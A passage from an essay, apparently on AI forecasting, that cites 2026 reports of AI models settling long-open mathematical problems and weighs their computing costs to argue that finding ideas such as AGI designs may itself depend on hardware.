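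The AI discoveries also fit the pattern that Ogburn and Thomas described. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both refuted the exponential time hypothesis on 16 October. Two refutations on one day, after 27 years without any, suggest that something necessary had just become available, and the obvious candidate is a sufficiently capable AI.

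Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing that result took. Figures for other problems vary enormously. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for up to 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That is up to a century of nonstop work for one agent, and eNCA's *OpenAI says AI solved one of math's hardest problems in days* (2026) puts the computing cost in the millions of dollars. But Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 each on ten problems that had been stuck for at least a decade. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many attempts at other problems failed.

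At the chip rental price that FutureTech uses, even $2,000 buys up to about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 60,000 years of computing on a supercomputer from around 1990. This excludes training the model, which takes vastly more computing at the leading laboratories.

I infer that finding ideas can itself require hardware. If the quickest way to find a missing idea is to have a machine search for it, then computers in 1988 were too weak both to run an AGI and to discover how to build one. Nobody has shown this for AGI, however, and people can search for ideas too. A person might have found the 3-SAT method in 2005, perhaps with a few hundred more mathematicians working on the problem.

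Mathematics is also a favorable case for either kind of search, because a computer can check a finished proof line by line. The only way to test a proposed design for a general intelligence is to build it and see what it can do, and in 1988 that meant waiting for a computer powerful enough to run it.
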